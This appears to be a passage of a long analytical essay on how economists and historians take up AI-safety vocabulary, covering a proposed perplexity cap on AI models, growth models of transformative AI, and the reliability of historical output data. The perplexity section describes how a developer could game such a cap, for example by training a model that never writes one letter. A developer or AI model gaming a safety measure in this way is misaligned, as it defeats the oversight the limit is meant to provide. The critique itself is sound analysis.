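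AI safety researchers also need public trust that only established disciplines can give them. Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the great majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. Safety researchers gained speed by leaving peer review and long training behind, but they gave up the trust that came with both. An economist who co-signs a warning about AI gives it some of that trust, and can ask for something in return.

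Economists therefore easily pass the first test, whether a party can decline the words without losing too much. They can write about AI in the language of growth theory, publish in the usual places and advise the usual ministries, and they may do better that way. Scholars who want posts or grants from AI safety organisations have less freedom, but most of what they lose by refusing the words is what any applicant loses by not knowing the subject of the job. The only evidence of losses that convenience cannot explain is a handful of personal accounts, which show that such losses happen but not how often.

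### Who chose the yardstick?

A November 2026 proposal on how to limit AI is a useful case for studying who sets the measures, because the participants argued openly about which ones to use.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and average this over a large sample. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. In natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

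overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was choosing among the equivalent of 2.7 options and the mathematical model among 2.1. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits that none of them would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

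Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They wrote that society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

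On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and praised the score as a research tool, but warned that as the basis for a limit it has drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to mitigate. The score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement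 learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise more technical objections in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that Pachocki had already conceded four problems, including that companies are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low the score can go. They add that a company could cheat by training a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. This trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might not be, so they want auditors who can read a company's training code and data. They still favour the proposal as a start.

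Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

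These criticisms are serious and came quickly, but nearly all of them came from the same circle. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions mostly from people at AI companies, at organisations that test AI models, and in the rationalist community. One is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of how the company measured the score. Ord helped to found effective altruism and wrote one of the books that Ahmed lists as the community's canon, so he had learned the vocabulary long before.

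In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026), an outsider who writes about online learning, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He may be right about the politics, since a limit with no number, inspector or penalty does not restrict much. But his commentary doesn't engage with the measure, and nobody working on the measure would have to change anything because of it.

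The companies proposed the measure because only they had the figures. Machine-learning researchers and rationalists understood it, so they could improve or reject it. Other disciplines could contribute mainly to the parts that OpenAI left blank. Economists know a lot about what happens when officials turn a statistic into a target, security scholars study how rivals check on each other, and lawyers could draft a penalty. The limits would fail without good answers to these questions, but the questions arise only after someone has decided that the limits should apply to how well a model predicts text.

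That order has a reasonable defence. The debate about AI's future has had no number like the geometers' 317,206,375, and perplexity could become one. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts for all the companies. A measure proposed by historians would probably be harder to check.

The fourth test is who sets the questions and measures. In this case it is nevertheless the AI companies, with rationalists as their best-informed critics. Kaplan's reply shows that the companies can disagree about how much weight the measure should carry, but the discussion was still about loss curves. In 2027, Lorica would rather watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. An economist or a historian of technology could help define either of those measures without understanding logarithms.

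## What do economists gain and lose by adopting the vocabulary?

Economists who write about the future of AI usually take their premise from the people building it and their method from economics. One worry is that they have accepted AI companies' forecasts too easily. Some rationalists have the opposite worry, that training in economics may stop economists from taking the forecasts seriously enough.

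### Who has adopted it

In April 2026 a contributor to LessWrong complained that probably fewer than a dozen economists took transformative AI seriously. They put much of the blame on Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, whose 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" predicted that AI would have a very small effect. Some readers thought the count was far too low, and one doubted that a single paper could explain scepticism that predated it.

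The count was too low. Economists had met at Stanford in September 2025 for a conference of the American National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and their sixteen papers make up the volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, begins with a prediction from leading AI laboratories that systems able to match people at almost all mental work may arrive within a decade. Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that such technology exists. He described it with a phrase from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that equal or surpass the world's best minds and work 10 to 100 times faster. One chapter turns the phrase into a formal model of "genius on demand".

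Reasoning from an assumption is normal in economics, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when or whether this one will come true. But this assumption, written by the head of an AI company, determined what sixteen teams of economists worked on.

Economists who adopt the vocabulary were not necessarily pushed into it. In his article *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) recalls studying the subject for nearly a decade because of the steady progress in machine learning. He started well before large grants or worried governments gave economists a reason to.

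The vocabulary reached the top of the profession on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short statement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) quotes its three points in full. According to the signatories, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They conclude that economists, officials and technology leaders must act now to understand "the economics of transformative AI" and to steer AI so that it complements people.

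The statement uses Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", and its comparison with the Industrial Revolution is close to his definition. But it does not contain *timelines*, *takeoff*, *alignment* or *p(doom)*, and words such as "incentives", "institutions" and "complements" are ordinary in economics.

Acemoglu signed the statement, as did Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. In 2024 he had estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that does not come from adding workers and machines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places this estimate at the sceptical end of the literature. Recent advances had made him more worried about disruption in the near term, but he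 welcomed the statement as a call to "redirect" AI, a long-standing theme of his. A signature therefore doesn't show that an economist accepts the laboratories' forecasts.

### The model that Epoch AI built

Growth models of AI are a good test of Galison's suspicion that the stronger side supplies the words and the weaker side the syntax, because economists have to write the models' rules as equations.

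One of them is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is a simulation that anyone can run on its website. It joins three parts:

1. **AI development.** Spending on chips and on better algorithms increases the compute that AI systems can use.
2. **Automation.** As compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks.
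3. **Growth.** New ideas raise output, though they get harder to find. The model works out how much people would choose to invest, and it includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to build everything at once.

Higher output can then pay for more chips, so the parts form a loop. The words *compute* and *algorithms* come from machine learning. The rules for how investment, ideas and output affect each other come from growth theory. The general design, called an integrated assessment model, comes from climate economics, where such models link emissions to economic damage. Epoch AI wrote its paper to explain AI development to economists and economic concepts to the AI community, a role much like that of the interpreters at the Brazilian steelworks.

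### What "90 per cent automated" leaves out

Forecasters often describe a future level of AI by the share of tasks it can do. A small example shows why an economist would want to know more than that share.

Suppose that AI takes over 90 per cent of the tasks in an economy and does each of them at 100 times the human rate. People keep doing the other 10 per cent at the old rate, and those who lost their tasks do not move into the remaining ones. Economists would commonly write total output, with the starting level as 1, like this:

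*Y* = (0.9 × 100^*ρ* + 0.1)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, like engines and car bodies, since spare engines are of little use without bodies. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, like train and coach journeys.

If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and 100^−1 is 0.01, so the bracket is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, and output is 1/0.109, or about 9 times the starting level. If *σ* is 2, *ρ* is 0.5, so the bracket is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 = 9.1, and output is 9.1 squared, or about 83 times the starting level. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is 100^0.9, or about 63.

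| *σ* | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 53 |
| 0.61 | 20 | 64 |
| 1 | 63 | 79 |
| 2 | 83 | 87 |

The phrase "90 per cent automated" is the same in every row. Epoch AI uses 0.61 in GATE, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives 0.5 to 0.67 as the usual range. Even within this range, output with idle workers could rise 9-fold or 28-fold.

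The right-hand column assumes that everyone who lost a task moves to the tasks AI can't do and does them just as well, so each of those tasks has ten times as many workers. The value of *σ* then matters much less. Clerks cannot all become nurses or electricians within a year, so the true figure would lie between the columns. How close it gets to the right-hand figure depends on training, wages and where people are willing to live, which are not facts about AI.

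Low values of *σ* also change which kind of AI progress raises output most. With *σ* at 0.5, 90 per cent of tasks automated and displaced workers idle, infinitely fast AI could raise output only 10-fold, because the tasks still done by humans limit the total. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate an economy's costs. Automating 99 per cent of tasks, with AI at its original speed, would raise output 50-fold. In the NBER volume, Ben Jones similarly concludes that in research and development, covering more tasks matters more than being superhumanly good at a few.

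The phrase doesn't give a growth rate either. A 9-fold rise is about 4.5 per cent a year over 50 years and about 55 per cent over five.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), *σ* also affects how far automation spreads. If tasks are complements, machines do a growing share of them. If tasks are good substitutes, investment can flow to those where machines already have plenty of data and work well, so automation might in principle stay limited to those tasks.

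These assumptions help to explain why forecasts differ so much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published estimates ranging from 0.1 to 30 per cent for how much AI would add to annual growth over the next decade. It traces the gap to three assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that people can already test.

### An economist's version of the intelligence explosion

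Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, applies the same kind of formula to AI research. He asks whether Good's intelligence explosion could happen without more chips or human researchers, and calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency alone eventually fails because the remaining human tasks hold up the work. Capability alone fails because a fixed stock of chips gets spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires two returns to be greater than 1:

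- Efficiency returns = *λη*/*β*
- Capability returns = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*)

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, research per unit of compute rises by *η* per cent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by *μ* per cent. The parameter *λ* adjusts for duplicated research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A return above 1 means that each doubling of research effort improves AI enough to more than double research effort again.

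Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew values from the uncertain ranges. The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, and knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

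The efficiency condition doesn't contain *σ*. Economics explains why we need the quantity most likely to decide the matter, but machine-learning researchers measure it, and their estimates differ tenfold. So the worked example doesn't show that economists always have the missing number.

Economists also changed their own rules in the exchange. In the standard growth model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He thought this implausible and switched to a model of separate tasks. He also had to use data from METR, a charity that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This length has been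 doubling every four to seven months.

Galison's pattern therefore holds quite well for these models. The AI side supplied the words *compute*, *intelligence explosion* and *automation of AI research*, and economists supplied the production functions and elasticities. The rules have also spread beyond economists. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a growth model in the style of the economist Charles Jones. But economists are not the weaker party, as radio engineers were, so power may have little to do with the pattern. It may have arisen because AI researchers had a new input to production and economists already had equations that could take any new input.

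### What economists gain

The clearest gain is a set of questions that used to look idle. In the NBER volume, Pascual Restrepo asks what happens to wages when machines can do any essential job, and finds that wages may settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. Labour's share of income then approaches zero. Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask what governments should tax if that happens, since most rely heavily on taxing wages. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reopen Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people in a market. They think AI might be able to.

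Charles Jones's chapter is probably the best example of an economist improving on the vocabulary. *P(doom)* is a probability, which isn't enough on its own to decide what to do. Jones starts from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying and asks how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. His baseline estimates are around 16 per cent of national income a year, and he thinks more than 1 per cent is likely to be justified. Readers who think the risk is tiny can enter their own estimate and calculate a different budget.

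Economists also gain influence. Officials already listened to them about jobs and taxes, and now listen to those who can talk about transformative AI, the subject that worries governments most. Economists also gain access to AI companies. Korinek signed the July statement while on leave at Anthropic, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too.

The data are a more mixed gain. Economists who study jobs use the term "AI exposure" for how much of an occupation AI could affect. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it. Two use logs of workers' conversations, one with Claude and the other with Microsoft's Copilot. A third asks human experts which skills AI could replace, a fourth asks ChatGPT to grade its own usefulness, and a fifth counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The measures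 disagree most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the workers people most want to flag as at risk. Only the AI companies have the logs, so economists depend on those companies to learn what people actually do with AI.

### What drops out of view

The NBER volume is evidence that economists can adopt the vocabulary and still consider most of the subjects they might be expected to neglect, such as the costs of adopting AI, who gets the gains, institutions and prices. Ben Jones writes about experiments, regulators and slow adopters. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show that a country which imports AI from a monopolist could lose twice, because its workers lose jobs and the monopolist takes much of the benefit. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets nine challenges for the field, including income distribution, decision-making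 power and the transition.

Economists are more likely to lose their usual topics when people closer to the AI companies decide which topics matter. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker of METR urges economists to work above all on *timelines* and *take-off*, and on the policies that should follow. He considers labour markets and the spread of AI through the economy central only insofar as they affect the productive capacity controlled by the big AI companies. He calls studies of how people use existing AI "very much not first-order". An economist who followed this advice would drop most of what labour economists know how to do.

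Becker's ranking of priorities may be right. If AI is about to speed up its own development enormously, a careful study of last year's chatbots will not be much use. But the ranking depends on that forecast, so an economist who accepts the ranking has already accepted the forecast, which is the point in dispute.

Definitions can have the same effect less visibly. *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), a draft by Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at OpenAI and now works at METR, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. Cunningham then treats AGI as extra workers in a standard equation where labour earns two thirds of national income. He starts with 100 million such workers in America and doubles their number every year.

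In his draft, Cunningham calculates that doubling the labour force every year would raise output by a third each year. That looks like a slip, because with labour's share at two-thirds the equation gives 2^(2/3), or 59 per cent more output, even if the number of machines stays the same. The correction strengthens his case. Once investment catches up, output roughly doubles every year until land, energy or minerals run short.

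He answers several objections, including that the economy would adapt slowly. He argues that the delay hardly matters even if the economy takes 20 years to close half the gap between what it produces and what it could produce, because potential output is 32 times its starting level after five years. Closing 3.5 per cent of the gap each year then gives almost three times the original output by year five. This assumes that businesses adapt faster, in absolute terms, the further behind they fall. An economist who studies how firms reorganise could reasonably doubt that a hospital with 32 times as much untried technology would change 32 times as quickly.

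His answer about bottlenecks, by contrast, rests on a definition. If something that people do still holds back production, he says, then AI can't yet do everything, so AGI has not arrived. By his definition this is correct. In the worked example, automating 100 per cent of tasks raises output 100-fold whatever the value of *σ*, because no tasks are left for people to do. Economists who accept "AGI" in this sense give up their best objection before the argument starts. They can still ask how the economy gets from 90 to 100 per cent and how long that takes, which is the period that most people now alive would live through.

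Prices can also disappear from the argument. Cunningham used to say at OpenAI that the market for online labour was a rough guide to the value of artificial labour. Firms can already hire people over the internet but spend only a small part of their money that way, so cheap remote intelligence might be worth less than enthusiasts thought. He now thinks that the low demand reflects the quality of the labour on offer. He may be right, but his argument now depends on a judgement about quality, which nobody can look up the way they could look up a price.

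### Does economics mislead people about AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the opposite charge in an essay for a general audience, saying that economics courses make people worse at thinking about future AI. He uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and robots that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company. He has four complaints.

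- **Labour and capital.** Economists divide inputs into labour, which means people, and capital, which includes machines. AGI isn't human, so they file it under capital and expect it to behave like an injection-moulding machine.
- **Equilibrium.** Students learn to look for the price at which supply equals demand. A larger population does not make labour less valuable, because more people also create more things to do. Manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. AGI would have both properties, so demand would hold up while costs fell, and no price could settle the market.
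- **GDP.** Economists treat growth in gross domestic product as a measure of change, but a cheap technology could transform the world and barely show up in the figures.
- **Trade.** Economics courses teach that trading beats isolation. They do not teach that killing people and taking their property sometimes beats both.

One reader replied to Byrnes that a market can balance at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing, and that chips and electricity could become scarce enough to raise costs. Byrnes answered that the profit to be made from solving a shortage would push people, or AI systems, to design around it. The reader was right about equilibrium, but Byrnes's conclusion about explosive growth doesn't depend on that point. Cunningham reached the same conclusion from an equation that economists teach to first-year students.

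Economists in the NBER volume have made some of these complaints themselves. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz write that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Growiec has proposed dividing inputs into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, instead of into labour and capital. Growiec agreed with Byrnes, and another economist who read the essay said that colleagues were often slower than other people to see what AGI might do. A third reader thought the essay uncharitable, because doubts about superintelligence are common across universities and a growing number of economists do study transformative AI.

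*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* develops the complaint about trade, which is the hardest to answer. Most economic models assume that people have secure property rights. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database, and it lasts as long as a state is able and willing to enforce it. The essay discusses two more assumptions that AI could break. Models treat people as the only consumers, though AI systems with money and goals of their own might also spend. Models also take people's preferences as given, though much more capable systems might change them as easily as parents change a five-year-old's.

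A reader who sympathised with the essay asked for a model whose conclusion fails when these assumptions are relaxed. Predictions of explosive growth, or of a shrinking income share for workers, seemed to hold even then. The essay names Acemoglu's 2024 paper and an essay by Philip Trammell as examples, but deliberately doesn't examine either in detail. Until somebody does, the objection is a good reason to doubt such models' conclusions about human welfare, but a weaker reason to doubt their conclusions about output.

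### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Economists who expect modest effects may doubt that very capable AI is coming, or they may doubt that it would change much. Cunningham says he can't tell how much of the dispute is only a difference in how people define AGI. In 2025 he had argued that the dispute was mainly about AI and hardly about economics.

Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast the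 American economy under each.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent if that scenario happened, and 2.5 per cent without any assumption about AI. The difference would make the economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger, which is a large gain but not explosive growth.

The team then broke down the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 per cent from disagreement about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how capable AI would be. They concluded that Cunningham had it the wrong way round.

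This is the best evidence on the question, but it doesn't settle it. Disagreement about AI can add much to the spread of forecasts only if the scenarios lead to very different growth, and the economists thought they did not. The odds of the rapid scenario would matter a great deal to someone who expected it to bring 30 per cent growth. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different systems under the same label, and that the survey showed them historical growth figures, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the past. Cunningham replies that the rapid scenario comes close to his definition of AGI, and that he can't see how it would add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth.

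The survey does count against Byrnes in one way. The AI specialists expected growth of 5.3 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, which is more than the economists expected, but no group forecast anything near the tenfold acceleration that some authors discuss. If people without economics degrees also expect a fairly ordinary economy, the degrees can't be the main reason for expecting one.

### Applying the four tests

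Acemoglu is further evidence that economists can decline the vocabulary and lose little. He called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and the announcement of the July statement still featured his endorsement prominently. Economists may lose more by accepting the vocabulary, and not only at the journals. Becker tells them that being thought a crank is worth it, and says he knows senior professors who agree with him only in private. Cunningham expects both his economist friends and his AI friends to ask why he wastes time on certain ideas, the economists because they find the ideas obviously wrong and the AI friends because they find them obviously right.

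The AI field has also borrowed much from economics. Forecasters now use economists' growth equations to argue about takeoff, and AI companies use economists' categories to measure their products. OpenAI's economists built a test called GDPval by finding the most time-consuming tasks in the 44 occupations that contribute most to American GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. An engineer working without economists would probably not have chosen the test's 1,320 tasks that way.

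The disciplines are still distinct, but a mixed field is forming between them. The reading list for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's course *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill alongside the economists William Nordhaus and Acemoglu, and the course has two lectures on existential risk and growth. Becker notes that many of the most influential people working on the economics of AI have left university economics. If students begin to train directly in the mixed field, as they once did in microwave physics, this part of the exchange will have become an inter-language trading zone, though most economists will not be in it.

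Economists' biggest loss is control over the questions. The NBER conference started from Amodei's description, and Tadepalli started from the rationalists' intelligence explosion. Karger and colleagues had more control. Open Philanthropy paid for their survey, but a team of mostly economists wrote the scenarios. They counted an AI system as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, a rule that few forecasters outside economics would have thought of.

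## What do historians gain and lose by adopting the vocabulary?

AI forecasters use the past constantly, but mostly as numbers. Economists or other forecasters usually do the quantifying, so a historian who joins the debate tends to find a version of history already in use.

### How the past enters a forecast

Someone who wants to know whether AI will transform the economy can study AI itself, which psychologists call taking an inside view, or take an outside view and ask how often economies have been transformed before. The cases chosen for comparison are called the reference class, and the frequency of the event among them is the base rate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that adding an outside view makes predictions more accurate.

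Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that economic growth has sped up markedly at least twice in 10,000 years, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two accelerations in 100 centuries suggest a chance of about 2 per cent per century. But change used to be slow, so a forecaster might count doublings of world output instead of years. On Roodman's figures, output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is between 15 and 16 doublings, or a chance of about 13 per cent per doubling. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year doubles about four times in a century, so the same history then gives a chance of more than 40 per cent of at least one acceleration in the next hundred years.

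Historians would also question the count of two revolutions. They argue a great deal about periodisation, the division of the past into periods. Radiocarbon studies suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions at different times, so "the" agricultural revolution may be several events.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and the economists' statement of July 2026 also use the industrial revolution as a unit of size. But its size depends on what one measures. Roodman plots world output on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where both revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations" on a nearly straight line. The economic historian DeLong takes almost the opposite view in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), arguing that the technological singularity has already happened and that we call it the long nineteenth century. In his view,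 it changed work, necessity and freedom so deeply and quickly that people may never see such a change again. He wrote this when AI was far weaker, and his forecast may turn out wrong. But it shows that a historian can use the forecasters' word to dispute their forecast.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an article for general readers, that they evidently chose the day as a joke. When that day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The growth rate of the world's population had peaked in 1968 and then fallen by half.

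Roodman, who worked for Open Philanthropy, used the same kind of curve for world output:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is output, *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, the growth rate stays constant. If *B* is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next three doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. The full infinite series of doublings adds up to about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

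Roodman's full model adds random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a bad century affects all later growth. He fitted it to about three dozen estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The median year of the explosion was 2047, earlier than in the simple calculation, because the fitted curve implies that an economy of today's size should already be growing faster than it is.

He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural limits. In one version, where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a large acceleration.

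Forecasters link premodern growth to AI through a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. According to Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when rising output stopped producing a larger workforce. Forecasters think AI could restore it, because an economy could turn output directly into digital workers. The argument is stronger if the loop did speed up growth for thousands of years before it broke, which is a question about premodern history.

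### From guess to data point

Roodman's early population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, they wrote that there was "really nothing on which to base any calculations" before the nineteenth century, but they still gave figures.

Later datasets repeat many of these guesses. The economist Michael Kremer used them in a 1993 paper on population growth. Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past incomes are the standard source, used them to fill gaps and relied on them heavily for every date before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism. Agreement between Kremer's series and Maddison's is therefore not independent confirmation.

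Roodman reports that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but he explains that the estimators copied and adjusted one another's figures. Specialists on particular places disagree far more. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), an essay on a history blog, notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

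An error much smaller than these can reverse the trend. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. The table shows what happens if the 1 CE figure is too low by a third.

| Population in 1 CE | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Yearly growth, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (the atlas) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

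Growth speeds up by more than half with the atlas's figure but slows down with the higher one. McEvedy and Jones knew their figure was lower than other people's, and defended it partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. So anyone who tests the shape of human population growth on these numbers is partly testing what McEvedy and Jones assumed in 1978.

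Income is even harder to estimate. Roodman assumes that people lived on $400 a year up to 10,000 BCE, takes Maddison's figures for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In his series, income per person therefore drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Roodman acknowledges that this is a problem, because the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population between those dates and historians think the survivors' incomes rose.

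DeLong, who built one of the main series on world output, inferred ancient incomes from population growth rates, using the relationship between the two that held from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. He estimated that income rose from $404 to $494 between 1 CE and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's series to show that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. That pattern is partly built into the data, because DeLong derived the early incomes from population growth rates.

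Roodman gives bad data less weight, counting the earliest figures a third as much as modern ones. He also reran the model with all the past figures lower, and then higher, by amounts that grew with their uncertainty. The median date of the explosion moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This is a fair check on whether earlier authors guessed too high or too low overall, but it can't show whether they drew a smooth curve and read the numbers off it, because a smooth curve stays smooth when shifted.

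Historians are trained in source criticism, which means asking who produced a document, when, and for what purpose. If a figure turns out to have no source, a forecaster will usually widen the error bars, while a historian may discard the figure.

### Is a historian's story evidence?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, did much of this checking himself. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological datasets that, as far as he knew, economists had never analysed. He found "very little empirical support" for the claim that growth had risen with the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. A one-off change around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. He concluded that we know very little about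 premodern growth.

In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the figures for 1 CE to 1500 were probably useless, but thought this should hardly change anyone's mind. He argued that a model with three separate eras should start with lower odds than one smooth curve because it needs more parameters. In his view, people take the three eras seriously only because of a folk belief that the two revolutions were sudden, and that belief rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel had rejected.

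Garfinkel answered that in farming societies most people worked the land, energy came from plants and muscles, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and hardly anyone did organised research. He also cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that industry took off in England because trade had raised wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them affordable to run. On this account, the timing depended on a combination of high wages and cheap coal that few other places had, whereas in Roodman's model it depends only on the size of the economy and chance.

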